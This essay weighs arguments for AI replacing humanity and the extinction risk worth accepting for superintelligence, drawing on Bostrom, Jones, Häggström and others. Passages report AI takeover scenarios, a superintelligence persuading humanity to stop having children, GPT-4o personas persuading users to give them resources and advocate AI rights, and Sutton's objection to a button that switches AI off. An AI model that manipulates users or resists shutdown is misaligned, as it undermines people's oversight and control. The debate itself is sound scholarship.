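Shiller wrote about hypothetical creatures, before chatbots could hold a conversation, but today's successionists have real systems in mind. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, compares AIs to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children is too generous, because children inherit much of their parents' emotional make-up and grow up among adults strong enough to restrain them, and neither would be true of a superintelligence.

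Dan Faggella, who founded an AI research and publishing firm, would accept only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. His two main conditions are that the successor be conscious and that it be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, so a machine that merely won a fight for resources would not qualify. He calls the second condition autopoiesis, a biologist's word for self-making.

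*The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Sigal Samuel, 2026) describes a talk in which Faggella called consciousness a flame and humanity the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry it much further and have experiences people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The audience applauded loudly. Samuel's full report for Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), calls for a new humanism before the successionists win, and quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Successionism has clearly spread beyond philosophy journals, though a sympathetic audience doesn't show how common it is.

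### Whether successors would be conscious

A world of machines that experienced nothing would be a poor replacement for a world of people. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* suggests that few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they became superb pianists. If the sleepwalker's achievements seem pointless, the achievements of Bostrom's mindless outsourcers should seem pointless too.

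Some philosophers think knowledge, excellence and satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, even without conscious experience, so an unconscious civilisation could still contain something of value. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* accepts that this view is coherent but doubts that such goods would be worth much if nobody ever felt anything.

Shiller assumes that machines can be conscious and briefly explains why in a footnote. Neurons seem to control everything people do, and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do, so a machine with the right structure should behave as people do. People credit animals with experiences on similar grounds. He concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know a machine was conscious, but warns that sceptics who rely on this doubt alone will have no objection left if it is ever resolved. Faggella requires any successor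 to be conscious.

It isn't clear how anyone would test whether successors are conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) suggests that if humans are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete them will be at least as conscious as they are. If they are unlucky, only a few kinds of useful processing produce consciousness.

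Uncertainty about consciousness changes the earlier calculation. If unconscious creatures count for nothing, replacement raises expected total welfare only when the chance that the successors are conscious exceeds one in three, because the people's total of 480 is a third of the successors' 1,440. For average welfare, the chance must exceed two in three, because the people's average of 60 is two thirds of the successors' 90. A 40% chance would therefore be high enough to justify replacement by total welfare but not by average welfare. Both thresholds assume that people must either replace themselves now or never do so. But people could not undo a premature replacement, and if they waited for a better test of consciousness, they could still choose replacement later.

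### Whether their values would be worth having

Successors could have bad values even if they were conscious. In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by minds without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined a mind that had nearly every human value except a dislike of boredom, and which might find the best experience and repeat it forever. He thought very few possible goals would lead to anything like friendship or art, so he expected a successor chosen more or less at random to be worthless.

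Replacement by AI could turn out very differently depending on the AI. In the optimistic story Scott Alexander tells in Astral Codex Ten, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humanity fondly, argue about politics and make art that people couldn't understand. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips, including all records of human history. He expects something in between.

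Shiller would reply to Yudkowsky that the successors he has in mind are not random, because people would design them to be wise, loyal and good-humoured. But this assumes that designers can choose what a mind will value, which nobody can yet do reliably. Faggella might add that human values needn't be the last word, since people may be poor judges of what a far superior mind values. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as wanting a successor that stands above people as people stand above rodents.

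A more practical reply is that today's AI systems learn from human writing and so aren't random either. A comment on *Alignment and Succession* describes replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, as a form of successionism that doesn't maximise any single quantity. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every successor must be a paperclip maximiser, but it isn't a good reason to replace humans, because billions of copies of one character would be a very uniform population, and pleasant conversation doesn't show how a model would act if it controlled a planet.

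In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether people should be happy to hand it the future, two questions that are easy to confuse. A machine might deserve kindness because it can suffer, yet have aims that would waste everything it controlled. Christiano thought comparing them to children was misleading, since AIs might just as well resemble corporations. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also worried that developers could build AIs to attract sympathy, making it harder to tell which ones deserved it.

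He still took seriously the possibility that some unaligned AI would make a good successor. If such a system were easier to build than an aligned one, it could serve as a fallback when humanity was about to lose control anyway. In 2024, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça similarly proposed artificial heirs as insurance against an unavoidable catastrophe such as a runaway pandemic. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* points out a difficulty when the catastrophe is a rogue superintelligence, since heirs friendly and powerful enough to hold it off could presumably save humanity as well.

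Doubts about successors' values and consciousness compound. If there is an even chance that successors would be conscious and, independently, an even chance that their values would be worth having, the chance of both is only 25%. That is below the one-in-three threshold even on the total view.

### Loyalty to people, and to what already exists

Astral Codex Ten recounts that Larry Page, co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Many philosophers would say he was entitled to that preference. A father who rescues his daughter from drowning before rescuing two strangers does nothing wrong, and he wouldn't trade her for a kinder or healthier child. If humanity is like a family, people are entitled to keep the planet for their descendants even if others would enjoy it more.

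Shiller answers that attachments like these lead to well-known biases in favour of one's own sex, race or species, and that a fair judge would try to set them aside. But the father is biased too, and few people think he should set his bias aside. Loyalty to a species of billions is weaker than love for a daughter, and could be used to excuse cruelty. However, refusing to create someone is very different from mistreating someone who exists, so the comparison with racism will be stronger once there are conscious AIs to mistreat.

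Sutton would say AIs are family too. Perhaps they will be, but parents who have another child don't agree to give up the ones they already have. Shiller says making way would be good and decent but perhaps not obligatory, so he might agree with Musk about what people are permitted to do.

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist replacement that doesn't depend on loyalty. He argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. A museum director who would burn any painting as soon as a slightly better one could fill its space cares about how much beauty is on the walls but doesn't really care about any of the paintings. Torres describes utilitarians as treating people in much the same way, as interchangeable containers of value.

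Cohen's argument exposes a gap in Shiller's. Shiller asks what people have that artificial creatures couldn't also have, considers naturalness, and dismisses it as ad hoc. On Cohen's view, people don't need a special quality, because they are valuable and already here, and a creature that was better in every respect would still be a different thing. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler makes the related point that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. This would explain why the end of singing and family celebrations seems so terrible, even to people who would be dead by then.

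A successionist has two good answers to Cohen's principle. First, Cohen never said that existing things must always be kept, and Shiller promises a vast improvement. Second, Shiller's plan would kill nobody, since every human generation dies and gives way to another anyway, and small communities would preserve the species. But those communities would preserve less than they seem to. Similarly, a language with forty speakers still exists, but most of what people did with it is gone. Cohen's principle makes replacement harder to justify without ruling it out, and there is no agreed way to say how much better the successors would have to be.

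### The people who die, and what ends with them

Killing eight billion people to make room for successors would wrong each of those people, however valuable the successors were. This objection applies to a violent takeover but not to Shiller's plan, in which nobody dies early. A successionist could reply that enough good future lives would outweigh the deaths, but the same reasoning would permit killing anyone who could be replaced by someone happier, which most people would take as a reason to reject it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* describes a more hopeful possibility, a "benign" extinction in which the species disappears but its members live on as conscious AI systems. This would wrong far fewer people if a digital copy of someone really is that person and everyone had agreed to the change.

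If people agreed to be replaced, it could be hard to tell whether good arguments or expert manipulation had persuaded them. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres sees no obvious objection if it did this with good arguments and no coercion. But Kulveit notes that some personas of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without showing much progress in moral philosophy.

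Torres sorts views about extinction by separating the process of dying out from the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as this process. Further-loss views hold that the state afterwards is also bad, because there would be no more happiness, art or science. Pro-extinctionist views hold that the state afterwards would be better than humanity's continued existence, usually because life contains so much suffering or people do so much damage to nature.

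| View | A superintelligence kills everyone | People freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Worse still, because humanity's future is lost too | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world without people is an improvement | Good, or at least better than carrying on |

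Equivalence and further-loss views differ most clearly when comparing a disaster that kills almost everybody with one that kills everybody. If 8 billion people are alive, a disaster that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and one that kills everybody kills 80 million more. For an equivalence theorist, the second disaster is about 1% worse, plus whatever extra despair people feel at knowing that humanity is ending. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, thought the difference between 99% dying and everybody dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, but still thinks a violent extinction would be almost unimaginably terrible.

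If something intelligent survives, whether humanity has gone extinct depends on how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants of comparable moral status as human even if they aren't biological. Torres points out that, by Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence that killed every person and lived on would not have caused human extinction. Someone could therefore promise to prevent extinction while working to replace *Homo sapiens*. Torres's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, published in Truthdig, treats the hope that AI will replace humans as a distinct kind of pro-extinctionism. Many successionists would reject that label because they most fear a universe without minds.

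Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, says that Torres claims there is a gap in the literature without reviewing it, and that Torres never explains why these are the three main positions. Vilaça is partly right, because Torres makes large claims about what transhumanists or pro-extinctionists believe based on a few texts. But Vilaça doesn't name a missing position, and the hundreds of search results he cites don't establish that there is one.

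He also complains that Torres relies on imagined disasters with no evidence that they are likely, and that a vivid threat can distract people from better-supported ones. Torres doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone and asks only how bad it would be if it did, so these complaints don't undermine the argument. Vilaça's last complaint is fair. Torres associated Vilaça and Lavazza's work with "digital eugenics", though the two had proposed artificial heirs only for a humanity that was already doomed.

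### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that successionism appeals to people because ideas that relieve uncomfortable tensions tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Successionism relieves several of these tensions at once by presenting the builders as heroes and the loss as progress.

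People can come to believe that successors could make up for the loss by drawing on familiar attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice or the idea that AIs are humanity's children. AI systems may also help spread this belief. When a chatbot persona claims to be conscious, users can become protective of it and repeat what it told them.

This explanation can't show that successionism is false, because people can believe true things for comforting reasons. Kulveit sets aside the question of truth in the main argument and gives separate reasons for rejecting successionism, including that most people want their children to inherit the future. One reader commented that somebody could write much the same essay about the appeal of AI safety, and Kulveit admitted to having similar concerns about belief in doom. Another reader doubted that successionists feel any tension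 and thought most of them had never considered the downsides. The essay reports no surveys or experiments that could decide between these accounts.

If Kulveit is right, though, the popularity of successionism among AI developers is weak evidence for it, because they would find it attractive whether or not it was true. Similarly, attachment to their own existence may well explain why people reject Shiller's conclusion, as he says, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

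### What each position implies for the pace of development

Effective accelerationism is the clearest example of a view that favors hurrying. Its adherents want to speed up technological progress as much as possible, and Astral Codex Ten quotes a website that professes "no affinity for biological humans". Sutton's views also give some support to hurrying, since someone who sees controlling AI as a kind of bad parenting has less reason to wait until control is possible.

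Shiller's and Faggella's arguments support slowing down. Each wants a particular kind of successor, but nobody can yet test for consciousness or reliably give a machine good values. A race could easily produce a system that doesn't meet their conditions and then prevents anyone from building a better one. On the total view, a delay could be very valuable if it made a worthy successor more likely.

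Yudkowsky's argument supports a ban as long as a launch would probably produce worthless successors. Partiality and Cohen's principle support restrictions on systems that could displace people, but they don't count against superintelligence that helps people without displacing them. Equivalence theorists have to compare the deaths a launch might cause with those it might prevent, and could support or oppose it. Further-loss theorists have an additional reason for caution unless they think the successors would preserve what matters. Most pro-extinctionists would oppose a launch that risked killing everyone, whatever they think of the world afterwards.

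Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* distinguishes successionism, which would give AI the planet, from "handoverism", the view that people should put their own interests first but might be best served by aligned AIs in positions of control. Alexander, who finds handoverism plausible, compares government to rubbish collection: if robots do it better, people should let them. He also fears that a few humans with command of automated armies could seize power permanently. A handoverist would slow development until AIs were trustworthy enough to govern. Somebody who values self-government for its own sake would object even then, because governing, unlike collecting rubbish, involves deciding how people should live.

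A handover could also happen through gradual disempowerment, without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives its author's views rather than the company's, describes this as a common but mostly unspoken expectation in the technology industry. Shiller defends replacement on the conditions that the successors are designed to live well and that humans step aside willingly, so his argument does not support a handover that nobody chose. A successionist who accepted those conditions would have nearly as much reason as Yudkowsky to want gradual disempowerment stopped.

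## Setting the highest risk worth accepting

Launching superintelligence might kill everyone now alive, or it might give them far longer lives. If we count only these people, and assume that no successor could make up for humanity's extinction, above what chance of death should they refuse the launch?

### A rule for people now alive

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once, and if it succeeds, medicine stops people from ageing.

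He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For life after a successful launch, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that rate at every age would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 if x is below about 97%.

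The general rule also allows for how good those years are. Call the quality of a year of life q0 without a launch and q1 after a successful one, and call the yearly chance of dying m0 and m1. A constant yearly chance of death m gives an average of 1/m years, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If quality stays the same, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400, the limit is again 97%.

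Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections, and people who uploaded their minds could keep backup copies. But the figure assumes that people would be as safe after a launch as a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country is now. Nielsen's worry about "recipes for ruin" is a reason to doubt this. If the launch left people with an extra 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe every year, their life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 93, and the highest risk worth accepting would fall from 97% to 57%.

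The rule only adds up years of life, so x could equally stand for the expected share of people killed, as Bostrom notes in a footnote. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity at random, and gave the survivors 1,400 years each, would then be slightly better than no launch (3% of 1,400 is 42). Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender can answer that killing some people to benefit others is wrong in a way that running a shared risk is not. That may be true, but then expected years of life can't determine what is acceptable.

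Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. In his more elaborate models, each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. His middle setting, taken from studies in health economics, makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applying this to 40 and 1,400 years lowers the highest acceptable risk only to 93%.

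Preferring sooner to later makes a much bigger difference. Suppose people care 3% less about each year of life than about the year before it, because it is further off. The 40 years are then worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 only about 33, so the limit drops to 44%. (These two limits follow from Bostrom's formulas, though he doesn't report them.) Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to care less about one's own distant future. But someone who does care less could turn down an even chance of living for 1,400 years without making an arithmetic mistake.

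### Putting entailed losses into the rule

Bostrom expects life after a successful launch to be much better than life now. People who expect to lose their work, their say in government or their culture might disagree. We can represent their view in the rule by making q1 smaller than q0. The table below does this for three possible life expectancies after launch. It uses Bostrom's formula, but the assumptions about lost quality are not his.

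| Quality of a year after launch, compared with now | Limit if people live 1,400 more years | Limit if they live 200 | Limit if they live 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 90% | 67% |
| The same | 97% | 80% | 33% |
| Two thirds as good | 96% | 70% | 0 |
| Half as good | 94% | 60% | Never worth launching |
| A tenth as good | 71% | Never worth launching | Never worth launching |
| One thirty-fifth as good | 0 | Never worth launching | Never worth launching |

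It would be a terrible loss if each year of life after the launch were worth only a tenth as much as a year now. Someone who expected this would willingly give up nine of every ten of those years to make the remaining one as good as a year now. Yet with 1,400 years to come, the rule still permits a 71% risk of killing everyone. The limit falls to zero only when each year is worth one thirty-fifth as much as a year now, because the new life is thirty-five times as long.

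If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, losing a third of life's quality lowers the highest risk worth accepting from 33% to zero. For someone who discounts later years at 3%, a loss of about 44% lowers it to zero even if people live for 1,400 years. The argument over the losses superintelligence would entail therefore matters most to people who doubt the medical promises or care less about the far future. Almost any loss looks acceptable to someone who expects the full 1,400 years and values later years as much as earlier ones.

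But a quality weight only measures how well a life goes for the person living it. Someone may want their language to survive whether or not they are around to speak it, or value a forest they will never visit. The rule counts the loss of such things only if it makes somebody's life worse. People might even be happier once machines governed them, and q1 would then rise even though they had lost self-government.

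No positive weight is right for a person who wouldn't trade self-government for any number of extra years. The rule also gives no extra weight to losing everything at once. If a launch kills everyone, the loss is 40 years for each of eight billion people, with nothing added for the end of music or of the species.

Bostrom uses only positive weights, which leaves out lives worse than death, such as living permanently under a cruel tyranny run by machines. Suppose a year of such a life is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, and people would have to endure it for 1,400 years. Each percentage point of risk of that outcome would then count as much toward the limit as two percentage points of risk of death.

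### How much risk greater wealth would justify

Longer lives account for nearly all of Bostrom's 97%. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones first asks how much risk people should accept for greater wealth alone.

In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. It also has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. The only decision is how long to run it. If people survive, they keep the higher level of consumption for ever. For a growth rate g and a yearly risk δ, running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves humanity alive with probability e^(−δT). Expected utility is therefore proportional to

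e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c each year. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. The best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of American life at around $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of losing something worth six times consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of consumption. The gamble is worth taking at first. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and they should stop taking the gamble when v reaches 10.

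How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For v to rise by 4, consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is about one in three.

Economists measure how fast extra money loses value with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. At 2, Jones's utility function becomes

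u(c) = 7 − 1/c

with today's consumption set at 1. Life now scores 6, and infinite wealth would score only 7. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. At that point the AI has run for four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

The one-in-three figure is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, so even a society with log utility should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up". His model does establish that the answer depends heavily on how much better life gets as people grow richer.

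Jones leaves out entailed losses, but they are easy to add. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth can raise the value of a life only from 6 to 7. If superintelligence also took away goods worth more than a sixth of what life is worth now, no amount of wealth would make up for the loss, so launching would be a mistake even with no risk of extinction.

His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk, run once when people adopt the AI. It also allows for what would happen otherwise: 2% growth and 1% mortality a year. These are the highest risks that would be worth taking, including the case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once:

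| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For cautious people, halving mortality is worth far more than infinite money. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both affect the chance of dying, whereas extra consumption soon adds very little.

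The jump comes from lower mortality. Jones effectively discounts the future at 1% a year in this model, and mortality adds another 1%, so a life in which every year is equally good has a present value of 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain justifies up to a 25% chance of losing everything, even if nobody becomes richer.

This also explains much of the gap between Jones's 4% and Bostrom's 97%. If mortality in Jones's calculation fell to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400, longer life alone would justify accepting a 46% risk, close to the 44% that Bostrom's rule gives with a 3% discount. They therefore disagree less about risk than the 4% and 97% figures suggest. Jones's lowest limits are for an AI that makes people rich but doesn't improve their health.

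Another weakness of Jones's model is that it gives everyone the average gain in consumption. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which the gains go to the owners of machines, and a worker whose consumption didn't rise would have no reason to accept any risk for the sake of growth. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse. Adopting their view would lower his limits on acceptable risk.

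### How high the risk might be

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In another version of the question, which covered only cases where humans couldn't control the AI, the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so both medians are rough. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

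Professional forecasters have been less worried. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) put it at about 0.4%. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

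These surveys came before the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are old evidence about a fast-moving subject. Respondents also had various dates and kinds of disaster in mind, and they weren't estimating the risk of one immediate launch. Still, a rough comparison is useful:

| Limit | Is a 5% risk acceptable? | Is a 20% risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's rule, 1,400 years (97%) | Yes | Yes |
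| Bostrom's rule, 60 years (33%) | Yes | Yes |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, mortality halved (29%) | Yes | Yes |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, growth only (4.9%) | Just too high | No |
| Jones, risk aversion 3, growth only (1.9%) | No | No |

Someone who believes the medical promises can therefore accept a risk several times the median researcher's estimate, while someone who expects only wealth can't accept even that estimate. Settling whether the risk is 5% or 20% wouldn't change either person's decision, but good evidence about how superintelligence would affect life expectancy might change the second person's. The comparison favors a launch, however, because it treats any entailed loss as zero. The survey's "disempowerment" also covers outcomes that people would survive, which belong in q1 rather than in the chance of death.

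People can also choose a limit without a formula. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a number for himself, but he judges the present risk to be well into double digits, far above anything he would accept.

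He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one product at a time. If each new model had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, and developers considered each release acceptable by itself, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The limit has to cover all the risk taken on the way to superintelligence, including by rival companies, so a company that has used up half of it can't start again from zero with its next model.

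Decision theorists have long disputed whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which seems far too many for a software release. Häggström doesn't rule out such a risk on that calculation alone, but he thinks developers should convincingly show that a risk is small before they release a system.

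### Who gains from haste

An average limit hides large differences between people. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 85-year-old woman with 5 years left would then have 25, so by Bostrom's rule she should accept any risk below 80%. Her great-grandson, who has 60 years left, would have 80, so his limit is 25%.

If the risk is 40%, launching raises her expected remaining life from 5 years to 15 and lowers his from 60 to 48. She gains 10 years and he loses 12, so a planner who added up their years would not launch. A prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, might count her years double because she has few left. Her gain would then count as 20 against his loss of 12, and this planner would launch.

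Bostrom extends this reasoning to anyone who is ill, poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, and younger people can more easily wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the years that people of all ages have left is much smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

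Jones's first model gives a similar result for money. With a risk aversion of 2, an average American should let the AI run as long as the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and under 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow, quotes him as saying that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone who is poor. Poorer countries could therefore be more tolerant of AI's risks than rich ones. He adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person, even though they are not poor.

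This is a serious argument for haste, and healthy people tend to overlook it. But it depends on the benefits reaching the people it is meant to help. If a treatment took ten years to test and distribute, the 85-year-old woman would probably die before she could use it. Poor people might wait even longer, and the rise in food prices that Pueyo fears would hurt them first. Bostrom sets aside which countries and people would gain most. Poverty can also be reduced without risking everyone's life, so a poor man's willingness to gamble may be a better reason to give him money than to launch superintelligence early.

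The old may not be the worst off, since a great-grandmother with few years left has already had 85. Bostrom doesn't think this weakens her claim. He imagines a single dose of a treatment that could go to a child of 10 or a woman of 20, both of whom will die at 30 without it and at 50 with it. Giving it to the child merely because she has lived less seems wrong, since either would end up with the same total lifespan. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, and in rich countries this still tends to favour older people, because the young can expect decades of medical progress.

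Another view is that a life is complete at around seventy. On this view, people who have reached that age would gain little from launching superintelligence, while the young could lose decades they were counting on, so a fair planner should be much more cautious. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

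The study is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but weaker evidence for hurrying to launch superintelligence. Patients who won't give up five weeks of life to be healthy might not want to risk all their remaining time on a launch, even if taking that risk would lengthen their lives on average.

Many old people also care more about their grandchildren's prospects than about their own, which would make them less willing to gamble. Bostrom accepts this but points out that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and may want help to arrive in time for them. He thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out. That may be true among people who are already alive, but his argument doesn't cover future generations. A grandmother may also hope for great-great-grandchildren, who don't yet exist and so have no concern for her that could offset hers for them.

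### Whose permission it would take

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for neglecting preferences, future people and consent. He had long counted Bostrom among his biggest influences on AI, and the paper shocked him.

Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation measures people's well-being and largely ignores what else they want. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a believable one. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they misunderstand the facts or say what sounds respectable. Häggström regards overruling people on such grounds as paternalism, and thinks it comes nowhere near justifying a 95% chance of killing everyone.

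Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery works against him here, because even a surgeon who is sure that a frightened patient is misjudging the odds needs the patient's consent before operating.

The objection about future people is that many people alive today care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replies that he deliberately limited the paper to the person-affecting view. In a note to an online version, he says he originally planned an impersonal analysis as well, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". He adds that other important factors would also affect which timeline is best. His conclusion says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

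Häggström rejects this defence. He says it would let Bostrom make a bold case for speed and then, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that he was only exploring one point of view. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, and Bostrom is clear about the limits of his argument. But his abstract says without any condition that developing superintelligence is like surgery rather than Russian roulette, and busy officials may read no further. It is harder for Bostrom to answer the narrower objection that his rule leaves out some preferences of existing people. If a living woman wants humanity to outlast her, even a person-affecting calculation ought to include that preference. Including it would lower the highest acceptable risk, and the impersonal view would usually lower it much further.

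In his earlier paper, Häggström illustrates the problem of consent with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. AI developers, by contrast, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström finds a precedent in 1945, when physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. In their report, they judged this very unlikely but called for further work, and the test went ahead anyway.

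He concedes that informed consent, as doctors use the term, doesn't transfer easily to a technology that affects everyone. One refusal could stop almost any large project if each person had a veto, but without vetoes some people will face a risk they rejected. He therefore asks for collective consent to a launch, which nobody has by either of the standards he sets. In the earlier paper, the standard is elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in *Full speed ahead!* it is the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

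Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission Häggström criticizes. The best reply is that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to wait for a safer launch either, and a majority of healthy voters could condemn them to death without noticing. This is a good reason to give the old and the ill a real say in the decision, but it doesn't show that their wishes should prevail. Most people think that exposing someone to a new danger without permission is worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one, and a failed launch would also kill everybody who had voted against it.

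Polls give some idea of how such a vote might go in the United States. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restraint and chose the questions, so its results deserve some caution. But Gallup found similar views the same year, when 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

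Both polls are a year old and cover a country with about 4% of the world's people, most of them much richer than the global average. If Jones is right about poverty and risk, voters in poorer countries might be keener to go ahead. The 64% also combines people who want to wait with people who want to give up superintelligence for good. Someone who wants to wait for proof of safety may be much like a patient who would accept surgery from a better surgeon. The institute's respondents didn't have to say how small a chance of extinction would count as safe.

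## Choosing how long to wait

People can use a limit on risk to choose between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, but they could also launch it later. If research makes a launch safer every year, the risk might be too high now but acceptable in ten years, though some people alive today would die before then. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison could likewise postpone her operation in the hope of a safer method, but she might die first.

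### Weighing a safer launch against deaths in the meantime

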